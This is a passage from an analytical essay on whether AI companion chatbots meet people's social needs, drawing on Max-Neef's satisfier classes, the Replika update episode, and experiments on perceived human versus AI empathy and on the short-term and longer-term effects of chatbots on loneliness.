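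Researchers often explain why people respond to surrogates by saying that the brain evolved before television and can't easily tell real people from imitations. Murray et al. (2025), in *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds?*, apply this explanation to celebrities and fictional characters, and conclude that bonds with them can do a great deal to satisfy basic social needs. But the explanation fits equally well if surrogates only relieve the feeling of disconnection without meeting the need for connection. Gabriel and Schneider mention an experiment in which people felt excluded even when they knew that a computer program was leaving them out of a game. Their distress was mistaken, since nobody had excluded them, and comfort from a program could be mistaken in the same way.

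Gabriel, Valenti and Young themselves compare surrogates to appetite suppressants and caffeine, which reduce hunger and tiredness without providing food or sleep. Derrick and colleagues were more careful and left open whether surrogates fulfil the need for belonging or suppress it.

### Needs and the things that satisfy them

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef thought people confuse needs with the things they use to meet them. In *Human Scale Development*, written with Antonio Elizalde and Martín Hopenhayn, he argued that human needs are few and much the same everywhere. He counted nine: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He called the means of meeting them "satisfiers" and held that these vary between cultures. Food, for example, is a satisfier of the need for subsistence rather than a need itself.

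Satisfiers differ in how well they work and in what else they do. Max-Neef put them into five classes:

| Class | What it does | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synergic | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding |
| Singular | Meets one need and leaves the rest alone | Food aid |
| Inhibiting | Meets one need in a way that makes others harder to meet | Commercial television |
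| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of having met a need | Status symbols |
| Violator | Destroys the chance of meeting the need it claims to serve | The arms race |

A man who buys an expensive watch to feel that he is somebody gets the feeling for a while but is no clearer about who he is. Max-Neef added that a pseudo-satisfier may in time take away a person's chance of meeting the need, for instance if the man spends money on watches that he might have spent on learning to paint.

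A pseudo-satisfier gives a false sense of satisfaction, so critics of AI companions could apply the term to a chatbot for some parts of company but not others. Denise's comfort isn't false, because anyone who feels comforted has comfort. She also knows that the chatbot can't drive her to hospital. The term fits better where someone can feel that a need is met when it isn't. If her warm evenings with the chatbot leave her feeling that she belongs somewhere, when no group would notice her absence, the chatbot is a pseudo-satisfier of her need to belong.

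She might feel that she belongs without believing it, just as the most attached users in Sahandi and Banks's survey felt cared for while doubting that their AI could feel anything. Max-Neef's "false sense" could mean either a false belief or a misleading feeling. The practical effect depends on what she does next. Feeling that she belongs does little harm if she knows that she doesn't and still looks for a choir.

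So the same chatbot can be a singular satisfier of the need for comfort and a pseudo-satisfier of the need to belong. If it takes up evenings she would have spent with people, it is also an inhibiting satisfier. Keeler and Murphy (2026) suggest in *Chatbots and human-human relationships* that people may socialise less if they can get the benefits of a relationship without the effort of keeping one up, though they present this as a question for research.

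Max-Neef gives no test for deciding which class a satisfier belongs to. He lists charity and formal democracy as pseudo-satisfiers, though many people would classify them differently, and he meant communities to classify their own satisfiers through discussion. An outsider who calls someone's companion a pseudo-satisfier should at least be able to say which need it fails to meet and what the person wrongly believes she has.

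### A bond that a company can alter

An AI companion's maker can change how it behaves, even though a lasting bond seems at first to be what it provides best, since a chatbot doesn't die, move away or fall out with its user. Many Replika users expected their bonds to last, but in February 2023 the app's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company that month to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. Companions that had exchanged intimate messages with their users for months began refusing such messages or changing the subject.

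On the Reddit forum, users wrote about grief, and the moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka gave the feature back to people who had joined before February.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reaction to an update of the Replika app. Many users felt that their companion had lost its identity. Those who felt this most strongly mourned more, and thought less of the "new" companion than of the "original". In further studies, the researchers found that users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they owned.

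The mourning shows that the users were strongly attached, but not that they had a lasting bond, because the bond had always depended on a company's product decisions. The users thought it was stable when it wasn't, so this is a fairly clear case of a false sense of satisfaction.

Human relationships break down too, and people sometimes change beyond recognition. A stroke may change a husband's temperament so much that his wife says she has lost the man she married. A human lover may also decide to end the sexual part of a relationship, but he makes that decision himself and has to face his partner when he tells her. At Replika, people the users had never met made the decision for their own reasons, some of them possibly good.

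One remedy would be for users to keep a copy of the model on their own computers, where no company could alter it. The companion would last, but the user would have complete control of it. Users already have a good deal of control. One participant in *Digital Companionship* wanted to keep the "right to turn Replika off", and another could reset a conversation that had upset her. A human bond is valuable partly because the other person could leave and doesn't. A companion that only its user can change or switch off can't leave, so it doesn't stay with her in the way a friend of thirty years has.

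Better protection against such changes is still worth having. A company could give long notice or let existing users keep the old version. Changing a companion overnight can be cruel in the same way as replacing a widow's photographs of her husband with pictures of someone else.

### Comparing a chatbot with nothing

Most of these shortcomings appear when one compares a chatbot with a good friend. Paul Bloom makes an exception for people who can do nothing about their loneliness. If no human company is coming, he argues, the fair comparison is between the chatbot and nothing. A woman of ninety-one, for example, might be unable to leave her flat, have outlived her friends and never have had children. By Bloom's argument, it would be hard to justify refusing her the comfort of a chatbot because a friend would be better.

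The partial view makes this argument stronger, because the chatbot doesn't have to replace a friend to be worth having. If it gives her comfort and conversation, she gains two parts of company that she lacked. Saying she otherwise has nothing is a slight exaggeration, since she probably has a television and may have a favourite programme. So the chatbot needs to do more for her than the television does, which shouldn't be hard because it can answer her.

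The usual objection is that cheap substitutes weaken the effort to provide human company, as Sparrow and Sparrow feared would happen in care homes. Suppose a town has 200 housebound residents, and a council scheme sends volunteers to visit 60 of them. The council gives the other 140 an AI companion, and each of them is better off that evening. A year later residents have stopped complaining, so the council halves the scheme, and 30 people who used to have a visitor have a chatbot instead.

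Bloom's comparison was right for the 140 but not for the 30. He treats the absence of human company as a given, but for many people it is partly the result of what others chose to fund. The residents can't change that choice, but the council can. Being "better than nothing" is therefore a good reason for a lonely woman to use a chatbot, but not for a council to stop looking for volunteers.

This wouldn't mean the council should have withheld the chatbots. Leaving 140 people lonely so that their complaints protect someone else's visitor uses their misery as a bargaining tool, and they might reasonably protest. The cut also isn't inevitable, because the council could keep counting how many residents see a person each week, and not count a chatbot as a visitor any more than it would a radio. It is uncertain whether institutions would do this, and the more one doubts that they would, the stronger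 the objection is.

It is also easy to put people in Bloom's category too soon. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of AI Companions* that people with smaller social networks turn to chatbots more, and that this use doesn't fully substitute for human connection. But someone with a small network may still be able to build a larger one. A man of seventy who has just lost his wife may have nobody to talk to this month but several friends at the bowls club by next summer. Denise, who is fifty-four, in good health and new in town, could join a choir that meets on Thursdays.

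## Do people want the feeling, or a person behind it?

Comfort and being heard are the parts of company that a chatbot provides best, but their value to Denise may depend on who she thinks is providing them. According to the relation view, but not the experience view, a kind message is worth more if somebody meant it. Psychologists can test whether beliefs about the sender matter by sending people identical messages and varying what they say about who sent them, though they can't test what difference it would make if a chatbot had feelings.

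Anat Perry, the psychologist who thinks chatbots only mimic shared feeling, became interested in this question because of an episode at Koko, an online service where strangers support each other. According to a report on her talk in the student newspaper The Justice, *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Koko let users write messages with a language model. Its chief executive said recipients rated these messages well above those people wrote on their own, but Koko dropped the feature after a public controversy. Perry was struck that the messages seemed to stop working once people learned a machine had written them.

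### The same message from a person or a program

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of this question with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the reply and others that a person had. Those who thought it came from a person rated it as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The results held for long and short replies, different response delays and several language models.

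The difference was fairly small. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in the first study, which had 725 participants, Cohen's *d* (the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations) was 0.34 for empathy and 0.43 for a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.34 means that about 60% of the time, someone who thought a human sent the reply would rate it higher than someone who thought an AI did, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. When Zhao repeated the study with a different language model and 272 participants, *d* was 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for the other measure. Both of Zhao's groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, so even people who thought they were reading AI found the replies very empathic.

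The size of the gap depended on what the reply offered. Psychologists divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. In one study, researchers had the model write replies that each stressed one of these. People valued replies that showed understanding, with phrases like "it seems like you're very angry or sad", about equally under either label. They valued replies that shared a feeling or expressed care, such as "I'm here for you", more when they thought a person had sent them. Zhao found a similar pattern, although the gap for understanding narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.078), so a larger study might find a small one there too.

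This makes sense if people pay attention to what the words are about. "You seem angry" is about Denise and can be accurate and useful whoever writes it, but "I'm here for you" is about the sender, and it means much less if the sender can't be there for anyone. On the partial view, being understood and being cared about may be separate, and an AI that people know to be an AI loses less of its ability to make them feel understood than to make them feel cared about.

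Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated supposedly human replies lower when they suspected that AI had helped write them, though nobody had suggested it. Zhao's smaller study didn't find a significant effect of this kind. People may have found a reply hollow for some other reason and then concluded that AI had helped write it, in which case the suspicion didn't cause the low rating.

### Feeling close to an invented student

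*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) went beyond a single reply, in two randomised studies of 492 students in Germany. Each student spent about fifteen minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, using a procedure that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. The partners' answers had been written in advance, some by six real students and the rest by a language model, Google's PaLM 2, answering as six students it had invented. Afterwards, participants chose from nine pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

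In the first study, the researchers told everyone that their partner was human. When the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the invented students than to the real ones, with averages of 4.48 and 3.85. Partial eta squared was 0.030, meaning that the source of the answers accounted for about 3% of the variation left unexplained by other factors in the analysis. Small-talk questions produced no significant difference. The invented students disclosed more about themselves, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because opening up to a stranger is risky for them, but not for a language model.

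The second study used only the personal questions and varied the label as well as the source. Participants who thought their partner was human felt closer (4.17) than those who thought it was AI (3.72). The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation (partial eta squared = 0.015), a little less than Rubin and colleagues found for empathy. But people who believed they were talking to AI still moved up the nine-step scale by about one step during the exchange, compared with 1.2 steps for those who believed they were talking to a human.

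Participants also wrote answers about 8% shorter when they thought their partner was AI, and people who wrote more felt closer. Part of the label's effect may therefore come from how it changes people's own behavior.

The article's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", a stronger claim than the results support. To show that the AI's advantage depends on the label, the researchers would need a significant interaction between source and label, and they didn't find one (*p* = 0.155).

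### Choosing a human and preferring the AI's reply

Ratings show how people feel about a reply they have already received. Rubin and colleagues also offered participants a choice between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait for the person, some for days or weeks, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that those who chose to wait expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

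Some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written. They would get no reply, so they can't have been hoping for a better one. A hedonist can say that they expected to feel better knowing that someone had read their story, but it seems at least as natural to say that they wanted someone to read it.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied choice in more detail in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read it and rated it. They did this sixteen or twenty times. In the fourth study, participants described six of their own experiences, chose whether a human or an AI should answer each,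 and later received replies to one or two.

The labels in these studies were accurate, so the replies differed in wording as well as in label. People who chose a human got a reply written by a human, and people who chose AI got one from ChatGPT. The last column shows how much higher the AI replies scored on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first study and for feeling heard in the others.

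| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders, and others picked for their empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Strangers, answering the participant's own story | 58.4% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was mild compared with the 50% expected by chance, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies mostly chose AI. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller in the third study, where the human replies were good.

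AI replies may do well partly because they follow a formula people like. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compares 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people, and finds that a single sequence of moves fits 83–90% of the AI replies, while people's replies vary more. These moves can include validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they wrote. A participant who reads one such reply may find it perfect, but Denise has been reading them for a year and may now be able to predict how each one will end.

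### How far this resembles an experience machine

Wenger's participants faced something like a real version of Nozick's choice. They more often chose the option with a person behind it, even though the other tended to make them feel better. Unlike the deceived businessman's case, this choice seems to involve a sacrifice.

But Nozick tells his readers that life in the machine will feel better, while nobody told Wenger's participants that the AI's replies would. They may have expected a human's replies to feel better, as the people who waited for a human in Rubin's studies did. Someone who cares only about her own feelings will still choose a human if she wrongly thinks a human will comfort her more. In Wenger's first three studies, participants could have learned from the replies they read, but the averages don't show whether their choices changed over time. In the fourth, they made all their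 choices before reading anything. So the paradox could come partly from participants wrongly predicting which replies would feel better.

Researchers could test this by telling participants, truthfully, that most people feel more heard after reading the AI's reply than a human's, and then letting them choose which to receive. If most still chose the human's, that would be strong evidence that they were giving up some comfort for something else.

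The participants also knew which source they had chosen, whereas people in Nozick's machine forget that they are in it. This difference matters because Rubin and Kleinert found that people's beliefs about the source change how they feel. Someone who knows that no person wrote to her can't get all the comfort of believing that one did. The deceived participants in those two experiments were more like people in the machine, but they hadn't chosen to be deceived.

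The person behind the reply also offered little connection. In the first two studies, she was a research assistant who had written a few kind sentences weeks or months earlier, for nobody in particular, about a bereavement the participant was only imagining. A real experience machine would take away everyone the user loves. This difference may help explain why only about 58% of choices went to the research assistants, while 84% of people in Weijers's test refused the machine. Wenger and colleagues note that they compared AI with strangers, not with anyone the participant knew.

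### Empathy as a sign of what comes next

If people do want a person behind the words, one reason may be that empathy helps us predict how someone is likely to treat us later, as Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). When a colleague is kind about your divorce, you learn that she may be closer to you than you thought, and that you could probably rely on her again. Perry argues that empathy can't help us make these predictions when it takes little effort, becomes automatic, or is handed over to a machine.

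An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how easy a thoughtful message is to send. Suppose Denise thinks there is a 20% chance that a new neighbour would help her in a crisis. After she mentions a bad week, neighbours who would help send a thoughtful message 60% of the time, and neighbours who wouldn't help send one 10% of the time. If she gets a message, the chance that this neighbour would help rises from 20% to 60%. Now suppose everyone has an AI write such messages, and both kinds of neighbour send them 60% of the time. Getting a message then leaves the chance at 20%, even if the message is better written than before.

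The same reasoning applies to Denise's chatbot. Its kindness tonight is good evidence that it will be kind tomorrow, but she already knew that because it is kind to everyone. She can't learn from its kindness who would drive her to hospital.

Perry argues that a person's empathy is informative because it takes effort, and people don't spend their limited time and energy on just anyone. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), a conference abstract, mentions experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported. Wenger and colleagues found something similar. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard when the reply was human, and 0.72 more when it was AI.

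However, Wenger's participants also thought that the AI had made *more* effort than the humans. This is a problem for Perry's argument, because people who value effort for what it demands of the person making it shouldn't see much of it in a machine. Perhaps they rated the AI as if it were human, as Wenger and colleagues suggest, and only meant that the reply looked like hard work.

A more basic difficulty is that the supposed human in most of these experiments was an anonymous stranger whom the participant would never meet, so there was no future treatment for the stranger's kindness to predict. Perry could reply that we developed our reactions to kindness in ordinary life, where we usually see the kind person again, and that we still react this way in the laboratory, much as a photograph of food can make someone's mouth water. That is plausible, but it makes the proposal harder to test.

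### Prejudice against AI

A simpler explanation is that many people dislike AI and give lower ratings to anything labelled as AI. Wenger and colleagues accept that their participants' choices may reflect a general aversion to algorithms, and they cite research in which people also resisted AI advice about dating and moral dilemmas. If this aversion fully explains the results, the experiments don't show anything special about human company.

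A general dislike of AI doesn't fit all the results, though. It should lower the ratings of every kind of reply, but in Rubin's studies the label made little difference to replies that showed only understanding. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people judged replies to other people's experiences and preferred the AI's even when they knew which ones it had written. This result is weaker evidence, because the AI's wording may have been good enough to outweigh a real prejudice. The judges also weren't seeking comfort themselves, and someone who admires a condolence letter to a stranger may still want a letter from a person when her own father dies.

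The prejudice could be narrower, with people discounting only what AI says about its own feelings because they doubt it has any. But if they are right that it has none, this isn't really prejudice, just as it isn't prejudice to object that the "honey" in a jar is coloured syrup.

An experiment could distinguish Perry's proposal from a simple dislike of AI. Researchers would give everyone the same reply, telling half that it came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Within each half, some people would expect to work with the sender for the next month, and the others would expect no further contact. If Perry is right, the advantage of the human label should be much larger among people who expect to work with the sender. If people merely dislike AI, the advantage should be about the same whether or not they expect to work with the sender.

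It would also help to compare two human senders, one who spent ten minutes on a reply and one who clicked on a ready-made message. Dislike of AI gives no reason to prefer the first. Perry's experiments on effort come close to this comparison, and they support her proposal over the simple prejudice account. But they don't distinguish it from the relation view, which holds that people value someone taking trouble over them for its own sake rather than as a sign of future help. The people who waited just to be read are a bigger problem for Perry, because they wanted a reader even though one who never writes back offers no future help.

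### A loss that ratings can't record

All the experiments on labels change what people believe about their partner and then measure how they feel. On the relation view, it also matters whether the partner is a real person. The group that felt closest in Kleinert's experiments had personal conversations with students who didn't exist. If the ratings measure how well the exchange went, these participants did best. On the relation view, they had no one, while the people who felt less close to a real student at least got answers from somebody.

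More participants or a better questionnaire wouldn't solve this. A loss that people never feel can't change their answers, so the deceived businessman would have given his marriage the highest rating.

Kleinert and colleagues told participants the truth by email two weeks after data collection ended. It would have been worth asking them again then how much the conversation had meant to them. Some might not have minded, and others might have felt that they had told a personal story to nobody. Their answers would have shown what people care about once they know the truth, which is closer to the question of whether they want the feeling or a person behind it. A hedonist could still say that the only harm was the displeasure the email caused.

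The experiments do establish that believing a human sent a message adds to the feeling, and both views can explain that. On the relation view, people feel better because they think they have something they value. On the experience view, the belief is just one more cause of a good feeling.

### Wanting a human and needing one

People's choices are better evidence of what they want than their ratings are, and they are a good reason not to give someone an AI's reply when she has asked for a person's. But they aren't evidence of what she needs, just as a patient's sincere preference for branded tablets doesn't show that unbranded ones won't work.

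We also can't infer from their choices that the quarter of participants who mostly chose AI need people less than the others do. A man may prefer typing to a program because he hates to bother his brother, for example, and he may be the person who would be worst off if his brother stopped calling.

Wenger and colleagues cite some evidence that good experiences with AI make people less averse to it, so the same four studies might find different preferences in ten years. Even if people then chose AI 70% of the time, researchers would still have to check whether they were falling ill more often.

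## Does the relief last, and does it reduce time with people?

Many people feel better after talking to a chatbot, even those who would rather have talked to a person. On the experience view, this meets their need only if the feeling is reliable and lasts. On the function view, it also matters whether people who feel better then spend less time with other people, since isolation seems to carry health risks of its own. Researchers have studied these questions over periods from fifteen minutes to a year.

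### Fifteen minutes and a week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion called Jessie, chatting with another worker, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Before and afterwards, they rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale.

Loneliness fell by an average of 6.8 points among people who talked to the chatbot, 7.1 among those who talked to a person, and 3.1 among those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The fall was statistically significant in the chatbot group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group (*p* = 0.064). This doesn't show that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than the videos did, particularly as each group had only 37 to 58 people.

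The chatbot did about as well as a person, but the person was an anonymous worker whom the participant had just met and would probably never meet again. Fifteen minutes with a stranger is a low standard for human company, and the experiment didn't compare Jessie with anyone like Denise's sister.

Another group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them she was human. Only 32 people (37%) believed it, and their loneliness fell by 9.9 points. This fits the evidence that people get more from a message when they think a person sent it. But the sample is small, and people who found Jessie convincing may already have been enjoying the conversation more.

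De Freitas and colleagues then examined why the chatbot reduced loneliness by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same language model. One was Jessie, another was an assistant that helped with any topic but showed no emotion, and the third could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the third. People also rated how much the chatbot had made them feel heard, giving average scores of 71, 25 and 12 out of 100. In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for most of Jessie's advantage, and explained more of it than the chatbot's perceived competence did.

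The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the experiment is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because people rated how heard and how lonely they felt in the same sitting, and someone who had enjoyed the chat might have answered both questions more positively.

In the week-long study, Jessie ran on a newer model and could remember earlier conversations. The 314 people who finished talked to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day, while a control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions. The chat group's loneliness averaged 5.9 points lower after a chat than before it. Their ratings after chatting were also lower than the control group's, significantly so on four of the seven days.

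The control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day, though they only filled in a questionnaire that took a minute or two. De Freitas and colleagues suggest the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without a control group, someone comparing loneliness at the start and end of the week would have credited the chatbot with this improvement.

The gap between the two groups didn't grow significantly over the week, as it should have if each day's relief had added to the last. Talking to Jessie seems to have given people a similar amount of relief each day, apart from more on the first. The researchers measured relief straight after the conversation, so it's unclear how long it lasted.

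### Two weeks with a fellow student

*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen first-year student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who would listen, validate feelings and check in.

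According to UBC Psychology's press release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on day 15. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing an entry.

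The difference doesn't seem to come from the human partners being kinder. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students'. If receiving empathy were enough, the students who messaged Sam should have done best.

Li thinks a chatbot's company may fall short because it lacks the chance to give something back. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam, the chatbot, than towards each other, which fits the idea that being needed is a separate part of what people get from company. But the trial didn't isolate this, because a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways, such as being able to save you a seat in a lecture or bring you to a party. Petrova reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

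The human pairs also had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Each person was messaging someone whose face they knew and whom they might see again, rather than a stranger on the internet. Petrova notes that pairs who met only online might not have done so well.

Despite the null result, Sam could have had a small benefit that the trial missed. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. Comparing final scores between two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, though using the students' starting scores would raise that chance. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

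### How both results can be true

Suppose Denise's loneliness is 40 out of 100 every evening, falls to 34 when she talks to her chatbot, and is back at 40 by the next evening. A researcher who asks her before and after each conversation will correctly find a six-point fall every day of the study. One who asks her only at the start of the study and again before she chats on day 15 will find no change, which is also correct.

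The studies by De Freitas and Li asked similar questions about loneliness, including about feeling left out. But De Freitas and colleagues asked how people felt at that moment, just after the conversation, while Li and colleagues looked for a change that lasted to the end of two weeks.

A human partner can also offer more over time. A stranger and a chatbot can both seem pleasant and interested for fifteen minutes, but over two weeks the stranger can become someone who asks how your exam went because she took it too. If most of a person's advantage over a chatbot builds up slowly, a short experiment will make the two look alike.

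The results also depend on what the chatbot was compared with. Sitting alone with their thoughts made De Freitas's participants lonelier, and they did better with the chatbot. Li's students did no better with the chatbot than with keeping a journal, which takes a little effort and may itself do some good. The same chatbot could easily produce both results. For Denise, the relevant comparison is what she would otherwise do with the hour, which might be watching television, reading a novel or phoning someone.

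Even relief that disappears by morning could be worth having. If it lasts from eight o'clock until Denise falls asleep, she spends most of her evenings less lonely, and on the experience view those evenings count. Her answers to a questionnaire about how often she feels lonely should then improve eventually. If they don't, the relief is probably small or brief.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used a questionnaire of that kind. They randomly assigned 183 adults either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and took part on more than six days a week on average. The 155 who finished rated twenty statements about loneliness, from "never" to "often" feeling that way, at the start and after each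 week. They also completed a measure of social health, which covers things like feeling part of one's community.

The Replika group and the crossword group didn't differ significantly on either measure at any point.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. In De Freitas's week-long study, the gap between people who had just talked to Jessie and those who hadn't was only 0.14 standard deviations on two of the days for which the paper gives figures. If the real effect is that small, Guingrich and Graziano would probably have missed it, whether it was a benefit or a harm.

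The one difference they found was that the people with Replika agreed more strongly than the people with word games with statements such as "I want or need company right now", both after one week and after two. After the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 for the word-game group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that a chatbot works like an appetite suppressant and leaves people wanting company less, since people who talked to Replika wanted it more. Perhaps the conversations reminded them of what they were missing, or the word games may have distracted the people who played them from wanting company. The difference appeared and disappeared within three weeks, so it is best treated as a reason to measure the desire for company in longer trials.

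Participants also rated how much their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe it had improved their relationships with family and friends, and the correlation was strong (0.71 by the last day). But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the social health scale, which was designed to detect such improvements.

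They could still have been right if the scale was not sensitive enough to detect small changes, such as a slightly warmer phone call with a brother. A simpler explanation is that people who liked Replika credited it with benefits in general. Either way, a user's statement that her chatbot has made her more sociable is weak evidence that she sees more people.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The longest of these trials had no group without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked).

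By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, and Fang and colleagues point out that the changes could have come from holidays or the season.

The random assignment does allow a comparison between versions. People who used either voice ended up a little less lonely than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than people who chose their own. But these analyses adjusted for how long people talked, which depended partly on the version. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who talks for six minutes because the voice is charming may be quite different from someone who types for six minutes because she is miserable. Comparing them as if only the voice differed partly undoes the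 randomisation, so I treat these effects as provisional.

In Fang's trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. News reports about chatbots and loneliness often rely on this kind of result.

Nobody assigned people to heavy use, though. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He stops going out, feels lonely, and talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a day instead of five. By the end of the month he is a lonely heavy user, and researchers couldn't tell why from his scores before the breakup. The chatbot might have helped him. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

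The trials also provide little evidence about heavy use because participants spent so little time with the AI. Participants in Fang's study averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month. The committed users in Sahandi and Banks's survey spent more than twice that with their AI in a single week, and Denise spends an hour on most evenings. Results from such light use can't rule out either harm or benefit from heavier use.

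### Following users for longer

Studies that follow people who already use chatbots can cover heavier use and longer periods, but they lack random assignment. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in four waves. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite that study among those that link AI companions with greater loneliness, over-reliance or less social contact offline.

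Surveying the same people several times helps answer the question in Folk and Dunn's title, because researchers can check whether people who turn to a chatbot at one survey are lonelier at the next, and whether people who are lonely at one survey turn to a chatbot by the next. Both could happen at once. A lonely person might start using a chatbot, find that it takes up her evenings, become lonelier and use it more.

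But chatbot use may come before loneliness without causing it. A slowly failing marriage could lead a man to start talking to a chatbot in January and make him much lonelier by May. More surveys would help identify the cause only if at least one included a question about the marriage.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Each time, they measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. They also measured wellbeing with six statements, such as "I feel lonely" and "I am satisfied with my life".

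Three quarters of the people who returned were still using chatbots. Among them, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavy use at the start also predicted more confiding and more use for companionship later. Many people who keep using an AI companion seem to grow closer to it, which matters for the advice that it should be a temporary support.

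The results for wellbeing were small and indirect. How people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later, after adjusting for their earlier wellbeing and later use. But people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.42, in standard deviations), and people who used them intensively at that point had slightly lower wellbeing then (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.03. For companionship and confiding, the indirect effects were about −0.02.

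The year between the surveys helps establish the order of events only for the first step in that chain. The second step relates use to wellbeing at the same point in time, so it can't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues partly checked this by replacing later use with simulated mixtures of early and later use. The link with wellbeing stayed negative, but it shrank as they gave more weight to early use, which clearly came before the wellbeing measurement.

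Another difficulty is that only 37% of the original sample came back, mostly because nearly 60% had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for what happened to people during the year. The results would be too negative if users who had made new friends were too busy for paid surveys, or too positive if users who were doing much worse were more likely to drop out.

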